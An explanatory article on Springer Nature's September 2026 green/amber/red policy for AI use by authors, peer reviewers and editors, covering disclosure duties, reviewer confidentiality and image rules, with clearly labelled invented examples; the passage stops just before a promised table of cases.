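# Springer Nature's September 2026 rules on AI use by authors, peer reviewers and editors

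## What did Springer Nature announce, and what did it change?

Springer Nature is one of the world's largest academic publishers. Its journals include *Nature* and the many titles that carry the Springer name. Becker's Hospital Review's *ChatGPT can’t be an author, scientific journal editors and publishers say* put the total at nearly 3,000 journals in January 2023. The company says in its July 2026 press release, *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows*, that it publishes more journals and books than any other publisher.

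On 10 September 2026 Springer Nature announced new editorial policies on artificial intelligence (AI). They apply to authors, peer reviewers and editors, and classify uses of AI as green (permitted), amber (permitted with caution) or red (not permitted). Most of the rules concern generative AI, which produces new text, images, code or other content. The most common kind is the large language model (LLM), such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which is trained on text and writes and answers in ordinary language.

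### Who the rules bind

A research paper begins as a manuscript that its authors submit to a journal. An editor reads it first. At some journals the editor is a full-time employee of the publisher, and at many others the editor is a working academic who edits part-time. The editor may reject the manuscript at once if it falls outside the journal's subject or is plainly weak. Otherwise the editor invites outside experts, often two or three, to assess it, a process called peer review. The reviewers read the manuscript in confidence, write reports on its merits and faults, and advise the editor on whether to publish. The editor decides whether to accept the paper, reject it or ask the authors to revise it. A revised manuscript often goes back to the same reviewers. After acceptance the publisher typesets and publishes the paper.

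Editors choose reviewers mainly for their deep knowledge of the subject or its methods, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the policy page for Springer's journals as it stood in February 2026. Reviewers are responsible for the accuracy of their reports, and peer review depends on trust between people who mostly never meet. AI can damage that trust at each step. An author who lets an LLM invent a result misleads every later reader. A reviewer who pastes a manuscript into a public chatbot gives unpublished work to a technology company. If an editor leaves the decision to software, the authors have no one to dispute it with.

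The September rules are addressed to authors, reviewers and editors, but the publisher also uses its own AI in this process. In her June 2026 slides, *Ethical publishing in the age of AI* (Pedrotti, 2026), Barbara Pedrotti, a senior publisher at Springer Nature, listed tools that detect fake text, flag irrelevant references, match manuscripts with reviewers and suggest another journal for a rejected paper. According to the publishing news service Knowledgespeak, more than half of the company's journals handle peer review on Snapp, an in-house platform with built-in AI tools.

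### The announcement and the reasons for it

Springer Nature announced the rules in a press release on 10 September, *Springer Nature launches updated AI policies and guidance*, slightly after they had appeared. An extract on the website of the journal *Business & Information Systems Engineering*, *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026), is dated 08.2026 and already contains the whole green, amber and red scheme. Pedrotti was still teaching the old rules in June, so the wording seems to have changed over the summer. The release gave no starting date, so an author who submitted in August might not know which rules applied.

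Chinese reports give a later date, 15 September. In *施普林格·自然更新AI政策*, published in *China Science Daily*, 冯 (Feng Lifei, 2026) wrote that the publisher updated its policies that day. In *支持科研出版负责任和透明使用AI 施普林格·自然更新AI政策指引*, 孙 (Sun Zifa, 2026) reported from Beijing that the publisher informed the media that day. The second account fits the August extract better, since it makes 15 September the date of the notice in China.

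Springer Nature said it issued the rules because researchers, reviewers and editors increasingly want clear, practical guidance. It added that uses of AI differ too much for one answer to cover them all. Using AI to polish a sentence or clean a dataset carries fairly little risk. Using it to suggest a method or help interpret a result can influence a scientific judgement, and handing a review to an AI tool replaces that judgement altogether. The company says its policies are therefore based on how someone used AI, what effect that might have, how much risk it introduced and whether a human kept proper oversight, not just on whether AI was used.

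Speaking for the policy, chief publishing officer Harsh Jegadeesan said that AI can speed up discovery and improve research communication, but that "human accountability remains the cornerstone of research and publishing". Ellie Gendle, the head of journals policy, said that the uses of AI are changing fast, which makes it more important to "confidently distinguish between different use cases". Gendle also assumed that AI will spread to "an increasing range of research and publishing activities", provided people use it with care and disclose it.

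The company quantified the demand, saying that more than 70% see publisher guidance as increasingly important. The release doesn't identify the group surveyed, and it gives no sample, survey date or question. The Japanese version, *シュプリンガーネイチャー、責任あるAI活用を支援するため、AIに関する方針とガイダンスの改訂版を公開* (2026), doesn't identify the group either. Research Information's *Springer Nature launches framework on use of artificial intelligence* (2026) attributed the figure to researchers, while Feng and Sun both attributed it to authors who answered a survey. The release links the figure to the company's page on its AI principles, *AI approach & principles*, which as of June 2026 listed five principles but no survey result.

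The 70% figure might come from either of two surveys that Springer Nature had reported earlier in the year, though it appears in neither the July release on the first nor the April post on the second. The first survey, from March 2026, drew 10,480 qualified responses from 117 countries or economies. The second, run in 2025 with the consultancy TBI Communications, reached just over 1,000 researchers. *Researchers embrace AI. The disclosure gap is the challenge* (Trivedi, Matricardi and Kaindl, 2026) describes its results. Without a stated sample or question, the 70% figure is weak evidence, though the general claim is believable. In the second survey, a third of respondents said they had never disclosed their AI use when submitting or publishing, and Trivedi and colleagues interpreted the results as showing a shared gap in expectations and guidance.

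Springer Nature also faced a rise in ethics cases, which it did not mention in the release. Pedrotti reported that the number of recorded cases grew by 80% from 2024 to 2025. Only about 7.5% of incoming flags concerned AI, so AI can directly account for at most a small part of the caseload.

### The rules from 2023 to mid-2026

Springer Nature issued its first AI guidelines in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT became public. It barred LLMs from being credited as authors, because authors are accountable for their work and a tool cannot be. It also said that researchers who used an LLM should document this in the paper. This was permissive for its time. In the same week, another journal quoted by Becker's Hospital Review banned AI-written text outright and classed any breach as scientific misconduct.

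The rule for images was stricter. On 7 June 2023 the editors of *Nature* announced that they would not publish images, illustrations or videos made with generative AI. According to Artnet News' *Scientific Journal ‘Nature’ Says No to Publishing A.I.-Generated Images and Videos*, their reasons included the difficulty of verifying such images and attributing them to a source, as well as problems of consent. By February 2026 the policy for Springer's journals generally barred AI-generated images, with three exceptions: art from contracted agencies that had made it lawfully, images in articles specifically about AI, and output from tools built on scientific data that others could trace and check.

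By May 2024, *AI use by peer reviewers*, a page for the journal *Earth Systems and Environment*, asked reviewers not to upload manuscripts into generative AI tools while Springer Nature looked into giving them "access to safe AI tools". The publisher explained that manuscripts may contain sensitive or proprietary information and that the tools may produce false or biased statements. Reviewers who used AI to support any part of their evaluation had to say so in their report.

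An exemption for "AI assisted copy editing" mattered to far more people than any of this. Authors did not have to declare such editing, which Springer Nature defined as improving the readability, style, grammar, spelling, punctuation and tone of human-written text. The exemption covered changes to wording and formatting, but not "generative editorial work and autonomous content creation". An author could therefore run a whole manuscript through ChatGPT for smoother English without declaring it, provided the ideas and original text were the author's own.

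Even the publisher's staff struggled to state the disclosure duty consistently. On one slide, based on an essay by Avi Staiman for the blog *The Scholarly Kitchen*, Pedrotti listed language help, translation and idea generation as uses that need no disclosure, because they do not affect whether others can reproduce the work. The advice on a summary slide a little later was to declare any use of AI in research, writing, review or decisions.

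### Old and new side by side

The old rules in the table below come from *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* as of February 2026 and, for editors, from Pedrotti's slides. The new rules come from the company's guidance page, *AI guidance for researchers, editors and reviewers*, as of November 2026 and, for editors, from the August extract.

| Matter | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Copy editing with AI | No declaration needed | Authors should declare it |
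| Place of disclosure | Methods section, or another suitable part of the paper | Methods section for AI used in the research, plus an AI Use Declaration at the end of the paper, which also covers AI used to prepare the manuscript |
| Reviewers' use of tools | No manuscripts in generative AI tools | Secure or institutionally approved tools allowed, in some cases with limited manuscript content; no manuscripts in public or unsecured tools |
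| Images | No generative AI images, with a few exceptions | Generally none, with a few exceptions |
| Authorship | Humans only | Humans only |
| Editors | Same short advice as reviewers: judge for yourself, upload no manuscripts, declare AI use | Same framework as authors and reviewers, plus duties to assess other people's AI use, to intervene and to escalate |

The clearest reversal concerns copy editing. In March 2026, Springer Nature told authors that AI-assisted copy editing "does not need to be declared". By November, the same sentence in its guidance ended "should be declared". Springer Nature had also removed the definition of copy editing from the guidance page, although authors now need it more, because the framework puts polishing the language under green and "extensive copy editing" under amber.

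This change doesn't quite fit Springer Nature's description of its own policy. The company says it now focuses on how someone used AI rather than whether they used it. That is true of permission, since the three levels depend on the kind of use. But disclosure now depends less on how an author used AI. The old exemption covered using AI to tidy a text but not to create one. Now an author who only asked a chatbot to correct punctuation should declare it too.

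Journal papers now have a fixed spot for disclosing AI use, the AI Use Declaration, where authors point readers to the Methods section for details and confirm that they take full accountability for the work. In March 2026, Springer Nature's guidance listed the Methods section as the place to disclose in one passage and the introduction or acknowledgements in another. Part of the second instruction was meant for books, but an author reading quickly could easily have missed that.

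The new rules loosen the restrictions on reviewers, which is probably the largest change in practice. The old request covered every generative AI tool, however safe. Now a reviewer whose university has a suitable enterprise system may use it after checking its data policies, and may in some cases put manuscript content into it. Springer Nature says that confidentiality obligations "remain unchanged". Reviewers must still keep manuscripts secret, but the company now accepts that they can do so while using some AI tools. It has also continued the search for safe tools that the old policy mentioned. On 26 October 2026, six weeks after the new rules, it announced a partnership with Google's AI laboratory in *Springer Nature and Google DeepMind collaborate to enhance the peer review experience* (2026).

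The new rules give editors more work. The old journal policy had sections on authorship, images and peer reviewers, but none on editors. Under *Springer Nature journal policies*, editors must apply "proportional, risk-based judgement" to the AI use they come across, step in where accountability or transparency is unclear, and report breaches to their contact at the publisher. A part-time academic editor now has to decide whether an author's use of an LLM was green or amber, which editors rarely had to do under the old rules.

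Much else stayed the same. An LLM still cannot be an author, for the reason the company gave in January 2023. Authors are still responsible for everything in their papers and still may not use AI to fabricate data or citations. Reviewers must still form their own view and disclose any help from AI. Springer Nature also kept its ban on generative images, but dropped the sentence that justified it by citing unresolved legal questions. It reworded a neighbouring rule, which had required authors to disclose in the caption any "non-generative machine learning tools" they had applied to an existing image. Authors must now disclose any "non-generative use of tools", which includes using a generative program only to enhance an existing image.

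## How does the framework sort uses of AI into green, amber and red?

The framework rests on four principles, which Springer Nature states ahead of the colours in *Springer Nature journal policies*:

- People cannot hand their accountability to AI, whether for the content of a paper, the evaluation of it or the editor's decision.
- AI may support scholarly judgement but not replace it. It can help with clarity, efficiency and exploration, but it "must not determine conclusions, evaluations, or decisions".
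- Openness builds trust. People should declare their use of AI so that nobody has to guess what part it played.
- Confidentiality is mandatory. Nobody may give manuscripts, review reports or sensitive data to a public or unsecured AI system.

The framework grades most uses by its principle about judgement, so the colours show how far AI has moved from helping a person think to thinking for them. Any use, however trivial, can also become red if someone breaches confidentiality by putting protected material into the wrong tool.

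Springer Nature then asks each user to weigh the four points from its September announcement (how they used AI, the possible impact, the risk and the human oversight) and a fifth, whether the use preserved transparency and accountability. The fifth appears in *AI guidance for researchers, editors and reviewers* but not in the press release, *Springer Nature launches updated AI policies and guidance*, although a lack of transparency can be enough to make a use red. The questions are prompts for thought, and Springer Nature doesn't explain how to score the answers, how much impact is too much, or how to weigh a small risk against weak oversight. Most authors will probably go straight to the table of levels and look for the example closest to their case.

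### The three levels

For each level Springer Nature gives a definition, some tests (under the heading "expectations") and a list of examples.

Green uses are "assistive", meaning they help with expression, organisation or efficiency without affecting scientific judgement. A green use is probably reversible, someone can verify it, it adds no new intellectual content, and a human clearly remains accountable for any judgement. Polishing the language is the simplest example, because an author can compare the edited sentence with the original and change it back. Springer Nature also lists cleaning data and removing duplicates, suggesting how to structure or format sections, and translating or clarifying reviewers' comments. The two remaining examples, "comparing methodological options" and "stress-testing research questions", are more surprising. The second presumably means asking AI to look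 for weaknesses in the questions.

Amber is for "evaluative or interpretive" uses, where AI may influence how someone interprets, frames or judges the work, but a person stays in control. AI contributes to the reasoning and adds new intellectual content, so a person has to verify its contribution. That person's judgement must also be "demonstrable". Springer Nature doesn't say how to demonstrate it, but a saved record of the prompts and answers, with a note on why the researcher accepted or rejected each suggestion, would probably be enough.

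Most of the seven amber examples concern methods and data. AI may suggest an analytical or experimental approach, recommend a statistical test or model, look for patterns in exploratory analysis, or explain a model's output in plain language. It may also compare results with the existing literature, draft explanatory summaries, and provide "extensive copy editing or writing support".

Red covers uses that are opaque, replace an accountable human, produce output nobody can verify, or damage confidentiality or integrity. Springer Nature has added uses that break the law or violate the rights of others on its current guidance page. An author's use of AI could now be classed as red because it breaches copyright, even if the paper has no scientific fault.

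Four of the six red examples look like plain bans: fabricating data, citations or results; making AI an author or holding it accountable; delegating peer review to an LLM; and creating photorealistic deepfakes. The other two involve concealment. One is generating hypotheses, analyses or conclusions and "presenting them as human-derived", and the other is using an LLM for core research reasoning "without disclosure". The colour can therefore depend on what the researcher does afterwards. Letting an LLM reason through a central problem may still be amber if the researcher checks the result and declares the use, but it is red if the researcher doesn't disclose it.

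Springer Nature probably uses "opaque" to describe AI use that hides AI's part in the work from editors and readers. The word can't just mean that nobody can fully trace how an LLM arrives at an answer, because that is true of every LLM use, including polishing, which Springer Nature puts under green.

### Grading the use instead of the tool

Springer Nature applies the colours "according to risk level, not by tool type", so uses of the same chatbot can fall into all three categories. Using it to fix an author's grammar is green, using it to recommend a regression model is amber, and using it to write a review that the reviewer only signs is red.

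An earlier proposal would have graded the tools themselves. Staiman (2025), in *When Declarations Just Don’t Cut it*, urged publishers to give each AI tool a risk profile and to share a list of approved tools. A grammar corrector might be low-risk, and a tool that can analyze data high-risk. Staiman based the idea on the European Union's AI Act, which places heavier duties on personal surveillance than on restaurant recommendations.

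An editor can check a list of tools in seconds. But a list works poorly for a general-purpose chatbot, which corrects grammar and analyses data in the same window, and it goes out of date whenever a company adds a feature. Staiman also wanted publishers to separate substantive uses, such as analysing results, from nonsubstantive ones, such as formatting. Springer Nature's scheme is much closer to that part of the proposal.

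The type of tool still matters for confidentiality, because people may put protected material only into secure tools. The core principle of confidentiality bars manuscripts from public AI systems, which include free chatbots. Taken literally, it forbids authors from pasting an unpublished draft into a free chatbot to fix the English, even though fixing the English is the first use on the green list.

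Springer Nature probably doesn't intend this. In its list of duties for each role, it bans peer reviewers, but not authors, from uploading manuscripts. But it also tells everyone to keep confidential information out of prompts, and states no exception for an author's own draft. Translating reviewers' comments is also green, but it is even riskier, because review reports are among the documents that the principle protects and aren't the author's own work. A secure tool avoids both problems.

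### An invented paper, graded

In this invented example, a hospital team studies whether night shifts raise nurses' blood pressure, using several readings from each of 600 nurses. The team uses an LLM at five points, through a service its university has approved for confidential data. It declares the first four uses but presents the fifth, the paper's conclusion, as its own work. The clauses in the table come from *Springer Nature journal policies*.

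| What the AI does | Grade | Clause relied on | What would change the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes 40 duplicate records | Green | "Data cleaning and deduplication" | Red if nobody can verify the deletions |
| Recommends a test that allows for repeated readings from one nurse | Amber | "Recommending statistical tests or modelling approaches" | Perhaps green if the team named two tests and asked only for a comparison |
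| Finds that the rise occurs mainly in nurses over 50 | Amber | "Pattern identification in exploratory data analysis" | Red if the team passes the pattern off as its own hypothesis |
| Polishes the prose | Green | "Using an LLM to polish or refine the language" | Amber if the editing becomes extensive |
| Reads the results and drafts the conclusion | Red | Generating conclusions and "presenting them as human-derived" | Probably amber if the team had reached the conclusion and AI only worded it |

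Removing duplicates is green only because the team can check it. Two nurses on the same ward may share a surname and a birth date, and a careless match would delete a real person's record. If the team keeps the original file, it can find the mistake and restore the record. Without that file, the team can neither verify nor reverse the deletion, and output that nobody can verify is a mark of red. Much the same applies to data cleaning in general. Using AI to correct a misplaced decimal point is tidying, but using it to discard readings because they look too high is a scientific decision that may change the result.

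The team may take the AI's advice on the statistical test if they check it. Springer Nature tells authors to cross-check such suggestions with other tools or with an expert. Here, a statistician could quickly confirm that several readings from one nurse are not independent and that the recommended test accounts for this.

The age pattern may be due to chance, because a program that searches enough subgroups will find some that differ, and the data that suggested the pattern cannot also confirm it. The use stays amber if the team reports the pattern as an unexpected finding that needs testing on new data. But it becomes red if the introduction claims that the team set out to test whether age matters, because that presents an AI-generated hypothesis as the team's own.

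The AI decided what the results mean and the team adopted its conclusion, so this use also breaks the principle that AI must not determine conclusions. If the team had declared it, the red example would no longer fit exactly, but Springer Nature's press release rules out AI-generated conclusions without mentioning concealment.

Springer Nature grades each use of AI separately and gives no rule for combining the grades into one for the whole paper. If the nurses' team replaced the AI's conclusion with its own, the paper would have no red uses left. But AI would still have chosen the test and found the most interesting pattern, and a reader might fairly think it had done a good part of the science. The best safeguard is probably for editors to apply the amber requirement of demonstrable human judgement to the paper as a whole, though Springer Nature doesn't tell them to.

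### Where green runs into amber

The framework rates using AI to compare methods as green and using it to suggest them as amber. One reasonable basis for this distinction is that the researcher supplies the options for a comparison, whereas a suggestion from AI may include an option the researcher had never considered, which is new intellectual content.

That distinction is hard to keep to in a real conversation, though. A chatbot asked to compare two statistical tests, which is a green use, will usually finish by recommending one, which is amber. People also compare methods in order to choose one, so any useful comparison influences a scientific judgement, which green uses are not supposed to do.

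Stress-testing a research question is even harder to place. It means criticising the question, and "AI contributes to reasoning or critique" is one of Springer Nature's marks of an amber use. Springer Nature doesn't explain whether this test or its conflicting example should prevail.

Polishing and "extensive" copy editing differ in amount, but Springer Nature doesn't say how much editing counts as extensive. The test about new intellectual content suggests that changes of meaning should matter more than the number of edits. On that reading, an author with weak English who accepts a correction in every sentence is still in green if every claim stays the same. An author who lets an LLM change "may cause" to "causes" isn't, because that one edit turns a cautious claim into a firm one.

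Springer Nature's earlier definition of copy editing was more helpful here. It was still in *AI guidance for our researchers and communities* in March 2026 but has since been removed. It distinguished between kinds of editing, whereas the new definition distinguishes between amounts, and it required authors to agree that the edits reflected their original work. Cambridge University Press gives concrete examples in *Preparing your materials*. Authors need not declare basic spelling or language checks, the addition of single words or brief phrases, or minor formatting, and they should ask the journal's editorial office if in doubt. Cambridge uses this threshold to decide what authors declare, not what they may do, but Springer Nature could easily borrow the examples.

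Staiman explains in a note at the end of the article that ChatGPT wrote the first draft from Staiman's own lectures and slides. Staiman revised it, asked ChatGPT for feedback, made some of the changes and then had ChatGPT proofread the result. Although the ideas were Staiman's throughout, this goes well beyond polishing and would probably count as amber writing support under Springer Nature's scheme. Springer Nature tells authors on its guidance page not to have AI write entire manuscripts, but doesn't include this in its red examples.

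Springer Nature permits both green and amber uses, so the exact line between them matters little. In a doubtful case, it makes sense to assume amber. The author may then do some unnecessary checking and be open about a use that was green, but that is better than treating an amber use as green and perhaps skipping a check that mattered.

### May AI help to interpret data?

Springer Nature's guidance page contradicts itself about using AI to interpret data. Springer Nature advises authors not to use AI to "write entire manuscripts or interpret data", but in a table higher on the same page it rates "interpretive" uses amber, including plain-language explanations of a statistical model's output. In the press release, it also puts help with interpreting results in the middle level.

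The list probably has a different origin from the table. It was not on the page in March 2026, and it uses the term "AIGC" (AI-generated content), which Springer Nature doesn't use elsewhere on the page. Its headings and much of its wording match the first edition of *Guidelines on the Boundaries of AIGC Use in Academic Publishing*, which the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China (ISTIC) produced with Springer Nature, Elsevier and Wiley. ISTIC has since released a third edition, as Shenzhen University reported.

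In the part of that first edition on writing, ISTIC says that researchers should not use AI to interpret data or draw scientific conclusions. But in the part on statistics, it allows them to use AI to interpret data, as long as this does not replace their own interpretation. If Springer Nature did condense its list from these guidelines, it included the ban but left out the permission.

The two are compatible if AI may help a researcher understand the results but may not supply the interpretation that goes into the paper. A member of the nurses' team could ask a chatbot what a particular coefficient means, treat the answer as amber and check it against a textbook. If she pasted the chatbot's paragraph on why older nurses react more strongly to night work into the paper, the interpretation would come from AI. This reading fits the core principles and is probably what Springer Nature intends,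 but an author who reads only the list would conclude that both uses are forbidden.

### Graded rules or fixed bans?

The main argument for graded rules is that a single rule treats very different uses of AI alike. If the rule is only to declare AI use, an author who used it to correct some commas and an author who let it choose the analysis may write the same sentence. Staiman argued that when demands are this generic, many researchers either don't understand what publishers want or ignore them. Staiman runs a company called Academic Language Experts and so has a commercial interest in rules that treat language editing as low-risk, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

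Banning AI-written text altogether, as one journal did in January 2023, places the heaviest burden on people who write in a second language. ISTIC says that language should not be a barrier to academic communication, and that AI can help remove it. Because AI use is so common and hard to detect, a ban may also lead people to hide it from editors, who would rather know about it.

The STM Association, the trade association for academic publishers, also sorted uses of AI into categories in its *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025), but left each publisher to decide what to allow and what authors should declare. Springer Nature uses its colours to make that decision. The publisher Frontiers has also issued guidance meant to go beyond "allowed / not allowed" policies, according to Research Information's *Frontiers issues AI guidance spanning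 full publishing lifecycle*.

The best argument for fixed bans is that people can follow them without judging their own case. Springer Nature's old instruction to reviewers, not to upload manuscripts into generative AI tools, was very clear. A reviewer who wants to use AI now has to read a data policy and decide what "limited use of manuscript content" means, usually close to a deadline and with a personal interest in concluding that the use is allowed. Some harms are also permanent, since nobody can reliably take back a confidential manuscript once it has gone to a company that stores it. When the possible harm is this hard to undo, a simple rule may be justified even if it forbids some harmless uses.

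Graded rules also require more judgement from editors than a ban would. Hanneke, Hering and colleagues, writing about the journal *Business & Information Systems Engineering* before the new policy, worried about how journals can certify knowledge that comes from "opaque forms of human–AI collaboration". Neither approach solves that problem, because editors can't apply a ban or a grade to AI use they cannot see. When an author admits using AI, a ban would settle the matter, but under the framework the editor still has to decide whether the copy editing was extensive, and another editor may decide otherwise. Springer Nature could measure this by giving the same twenty cases to fifty editors and counting how often they choose the same colour. Neither the press release nor the guidance page mentions such a trial.

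The University of Hong Kong's *GPT (Ghost-Penman-Typist)* cites a 2025 survey by Kwon that found scientists split over using AI to write papers, so Springer Nature cannot appeal to a settled view among them.

The framework combines bans with graded rules. Red is largely a list of bans, which seems right for acts that are wrong in any amount, such as inventing data. Grading seems right for editing and analysis, where acceptability depends on how much AI is used and how its output is checked. The weakness is in Springer Nature's implementation, which gives the least help with amber uses, where people need the most. A few worked examples for each unclear boundary would be more useful than another principle.

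### Published reactions

Researchers, editors and research integrity specialists seem to have published very little about the framework. The early coverage mostly repeated the announcement. Research Information quoted Jegadeesan and Gendle, both of Springer Nature, but no one outside the company. In China, 冯 reported the policy without outside comment. LaLIST's *Springer Nature réactualise ses politiques et recommandations sur l'IA* (2026), from a French information service, is a two-sentence notice.

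On 2 October, Kuznetsov, Reinhart and Pulverer (2026) discussed where AI worsens the problems of scientific publishing and where it helps, in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a briefing for journalists in Germany. Their announced topic was the publishing system as a whole, not any one company's rules. Later that month, Times Higher Education's *Google DeepMind and Springer Nature to create AI peer review tool* (2026) reported on the planned review assistant. That project may draw more comment than the policy has, since Springer Nature will have to show that its tool supports reviewers without doing the delegated reviewing that it has just classed as red.

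## What must authors declare, and which AI images may they use?

Authors must still disclose any use of AI that they judge to be green or amber. Where they disclose it depends on whether AI helped with the research or with the manuscript.

### Where each disclosure goes

Authors should describe AI used in the research in the Methods section "as you would for any other methodological tool", Springer Nature says in *AI guidance for researchers, editors and reviewers*. The use of AI to prepare the manuscript goes in the AI Use Declaration. Authors who used AI only in the research also need a declaration, but in it they need only refer to the Methods section and accept accountability.

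Some uses could go in either the Methods section or the declaration. If an LLM chose which studies a review article covers, it affected the findings, so the Methods section seems right. If it only shortened the authors' own summary of those studies, the declaration should be enough. Springer Nature doesn't discuss such cases. Further down the page, in an answer about AI authorship, it still says that authors must document LLM use in the Methods section "or equivalent", without mentioning the declaration. The same answer was in *AI guidance for our researchers and communities* in March, so it is probably a leftover. But "or equivalent" is useful for essays and comment pieces, which have no Methods section.

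The STM Association encourages publishers to consider separately whether authors should declare AI use to the journal on submission and whether the published paper should include the declaration. Springer Nature puts both of its disclosures in the paper, so readers get the same information as the editor. But it doesn't ask authors who used no AI to say so. When a paper has no declaration, readers can't tell whether the authors used no AI or just didn't mention it.

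As of June 2026, Springer Nature asked authors in its *Book Publishing Policies* to document the use of an LLM in the acknowledgements, introduction or preface. Its guidance page still listed those three places in November, and it describes the AI Use Declaration only for papers, so book authors should probably keep documenting LLM use in one of those places. The June book policy still exempted copy editing, but in the November guidance Springer Nature asks authors to declare it and makes no exception for books. A sentence in the acknowledgements would satisfy both.

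### The end of the copy-editing exemption

The old exemption for AI-assisted copy editing covered improving text a person had written, but not generating new text. An author who gave an LLM five bullet points and asked for a paragraph therefore had to declare the LLM's use.

It was harder to tell whether the exemption covered translation. If a researcher drafts a paper in Chinese and an LLM translates it into English, the text is based on a person's writing, but the LLM produced all the English wording. The definition in the earlier journal policy, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, didn't mention translation. *AI editorial policy and guidance* (2024), from Springer Nature's education arm, Macmillan Education, counted both translation and cutting the word count as editorial uses that need no acknowledgement. The question matters less now that the exemption has ended, since authors should declare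 AI translation either way.

It is unclear how firm the new duty to declare AI copy editing is. Springer Nature says twice on its guidance page that copy editing "should be declared". But it also gives polishing the language as its first example of a green use, and says only that disclosing green uses "enhances trust and transparency". For amber uses, disclosure is a condition of permission. Someone who read only the table of levels could reasonably conclude that declaring a language edit is optional. The press release, *Springer Nature launches updated AI policies and guidance*, doesn't settle the question, because it refers to requiring "appropriate declarations" while accepting that many uses of AI are now routine.

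The stricter reading is probably right. The sentence on copy editing covers exactly this case, and Springer Nature reversed it on purpose. Also, "should" doesn't necessarily mean "may" in its guidance. The guidance tells reviewers they "should not" upload manuscripts to public AI systems, and *Springer Nature journal policies* says they "must not". That extract also lists disclosing AI use among authors' responsibilities, with no exemption for editing.

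There are reasonable arguments against the change. If nearly everyone declares language editing, readers learn little from the declarations, and the important ones become harder to spot. Declaring AI use may also harm authors. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) cites research by Reif and colleagues in which people judged employees who used AI help to be less competent and less motivated than those who had help from a person. It also cites evidence that reviewers are suspicious of AI-assisted manuscripts. Authors who write in a second language will have to declare language editing most often, so any such harm would fall mainly on them.

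However, AI copy editing can do more harm than the exemption implies. Springer Nature warns in *Book Publishing Policies* that an AI tool used for copy editing or translation may change the text of citations, and tells authors to check them afterwards. Knowing that an LLM was used on the manuscript helps an editor who later finds a reference to a paper that doesn't exist.

A careful author should declare AI copy editing. One sentence is enough to explain that AI changed only the language, and an author who leaves it out may have to explain the omission later. It is less clear where copy editing begins, because Springer Nature's wording covers an LLM "or other AI-tool" and sets no lower limit. Read very literally, it might include a word processor's spelling checker. It seems sensible to declare any tool that rewrote phrases or sentences, but not one that only underlined typing errors.

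Springer Nature requires less disclosure of itself than of authors. Some of its journals and books use in-house AI tools to help produce "accessory content", such as key points, glossary terms and plain-language summaries, which an author or editor then checks. On its guidance page, the company promises to declare substantive uses that go beyond this, but it makes no such promise about the summaries. A reader may therefore learn that an author used AI to correct punctuation, but not that the publisher used it to draft the summary at the top of the paper. This is partly excusable because the summary isn't part of the research, but many readers will read only the summary.

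### What a declaration should contain

Authors must declare the version of the tool, the dates of use, the prompts and the extent of AI's contribution, according to the part of Springer Nature's guidance that probably derives from the ISTIC guidelines. This is the publisher's fullest list of what a declaration must contain. Springer Nature doesn't specify whether the list applies equally to correcting punctuation and to statistical analysis.

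The list is reasonable for an analysis. Companies replace their models often, and a later version may give a different answer to the same question, so the version and date help a reader understand what happened. An analysis may use only a handful of prompts, which fit easily into a supplementary file.

For language editing, most of the list is impractical. The prompt usually contains the text to be edited, so publishing every prompt would mean publishing the draft, perhaps several times. Four co-authors who each used a chatbot for six months could have hundreds of prompts, some containing confidential material. Readers would get nearly everything they need from a shorter statement covering the tool, what it did, which parts of the paper it affected and perhaps the standard instruction.

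The extent of AI's contribution is the most useful item on the list and also the hardest to report. Ahmetoglu and colleagues describe an experiment by Zindulka and colleagues in which people wrote and generated ideas alone, with AI, or with a mixture of the two. A week later, many could not correctly say which ideas and sentences had been their own, and errors were most common when they had mixed the two. These were creative tasks, not research papers, but authors may have the same difficulty because a paper takes months and they usually write the declaration at the end. Keeping a short log from the start would help more than trying to remember.

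A form can also help authors write their declarations. Ahmetoglu and colleagues built one, called DAISY, that asks authors about their AI use and generates a statement. They based it on a review of the policies of 11 large publishers, including Springer Nature, and statements from 100 recent publications. In a study of 31 academic authors, statements made with the form were on average 127 characters longer than those written without it and met more of the researchers' criteria for completeness. Participants preferred the form's statements when they could edit them, and were no less comfortable about disclosing. The study is small, and a more complete statement is not necessarily more accurate, since the form still relies on what authors remember. Still, the results suggest that some declarations are incomplete because authors don't know what to write.

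Springer Nature offers no model wording on its guidance page. The two declarations below are illustrations that use an invented tool, ExampleChat, and invented studies.

> *Illustration 1: language editing.*
>
> AI Use Declaration: We used ExampleChat 3.2, through our university's secure service, between 4 and 9 October 2026 to correct grammar and shorten sentences in the Introduction and Discussion. Our standard instruction was "Correct the English without changing the meaning." We checked every change and every citation. We did not use AI in the research. We take full accountability for this work.

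> *Illustration 2: data analysis.*
>
> Methods: On 12 May 2026 we asked ExampleChat 3.2 to recommend a statistical model for repeated blood-pressure readings from the same nurses. It recommended a linear mixed model, which allows for repeated readings. Our statistician confirmed the choice and ran the analysis. On 20 May we used the same tool to search the data for subgroup differences. It found a larger rise in nurses over 50. We had not planned this comparison and report it as exploratory. Supplementary File 2 contains the prompts and answers.
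>
> AI Use Declaration: We used AI to help choose the statistical model and to explore the data, as the Methods section describes. We take full accountability for this work.

The second example is longer because a reader needs to know which decisions AI influenced and who checked them. "We used ExampleChat for data analysis" would be true but nearly useless, because it could describe anything from formatting data to discovering the main result. The sentence about nurses over 50 matters most because, without it, a reader might assume the team had predicted the pattern.

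Accountability statements are easy to write and give little information about what AI did. Ahmetoglu and colleagues cite a review of medical education articles in which the few disclosures mostly named the tool and affirmed the authors' responsibility. Springer Nature's declaration could easily produce more of these statements, because it points readers to the Methods section, which may not give any more detail.

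### Which images the rule covers

Springer Nature generally doesn't allow authors to publish generative AI images, even if they disclose them. The rule covers photographs, video and animation, scientific diagrams, collages, and 2D or 3D drawings or cartoons. It doesn't cover tables, flow charts or simple graphs, as long as they contain no images.

The exclusion for graphs is sensible because a bar chart represents numbers the author already has, and anyone with those numbers can check the bars. *Book Publishing Policies* gives a graph based on the author's own data as an example where AI raises no copyright concern. The exclusion applies only to the image rule, so the author should still declare the AI use, and a chart of invented data is still fabrication.

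When authors disclose in the caption that they enhanced an existing image with non-generative tools, the journal reviews the case and may reject the image. It makes sense to keep the original file, because an editor can hardly judge the enhancement without seeing what it changed.

The rules are stricter for images that record an experimental result. On its guidance page, Springer Nature prohibits using AI to directly generate or manipulate these images without its explicit approval. It allows changes to brightness or contrast that don't obscure the original information.

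The table applies these rules to some invented cases.

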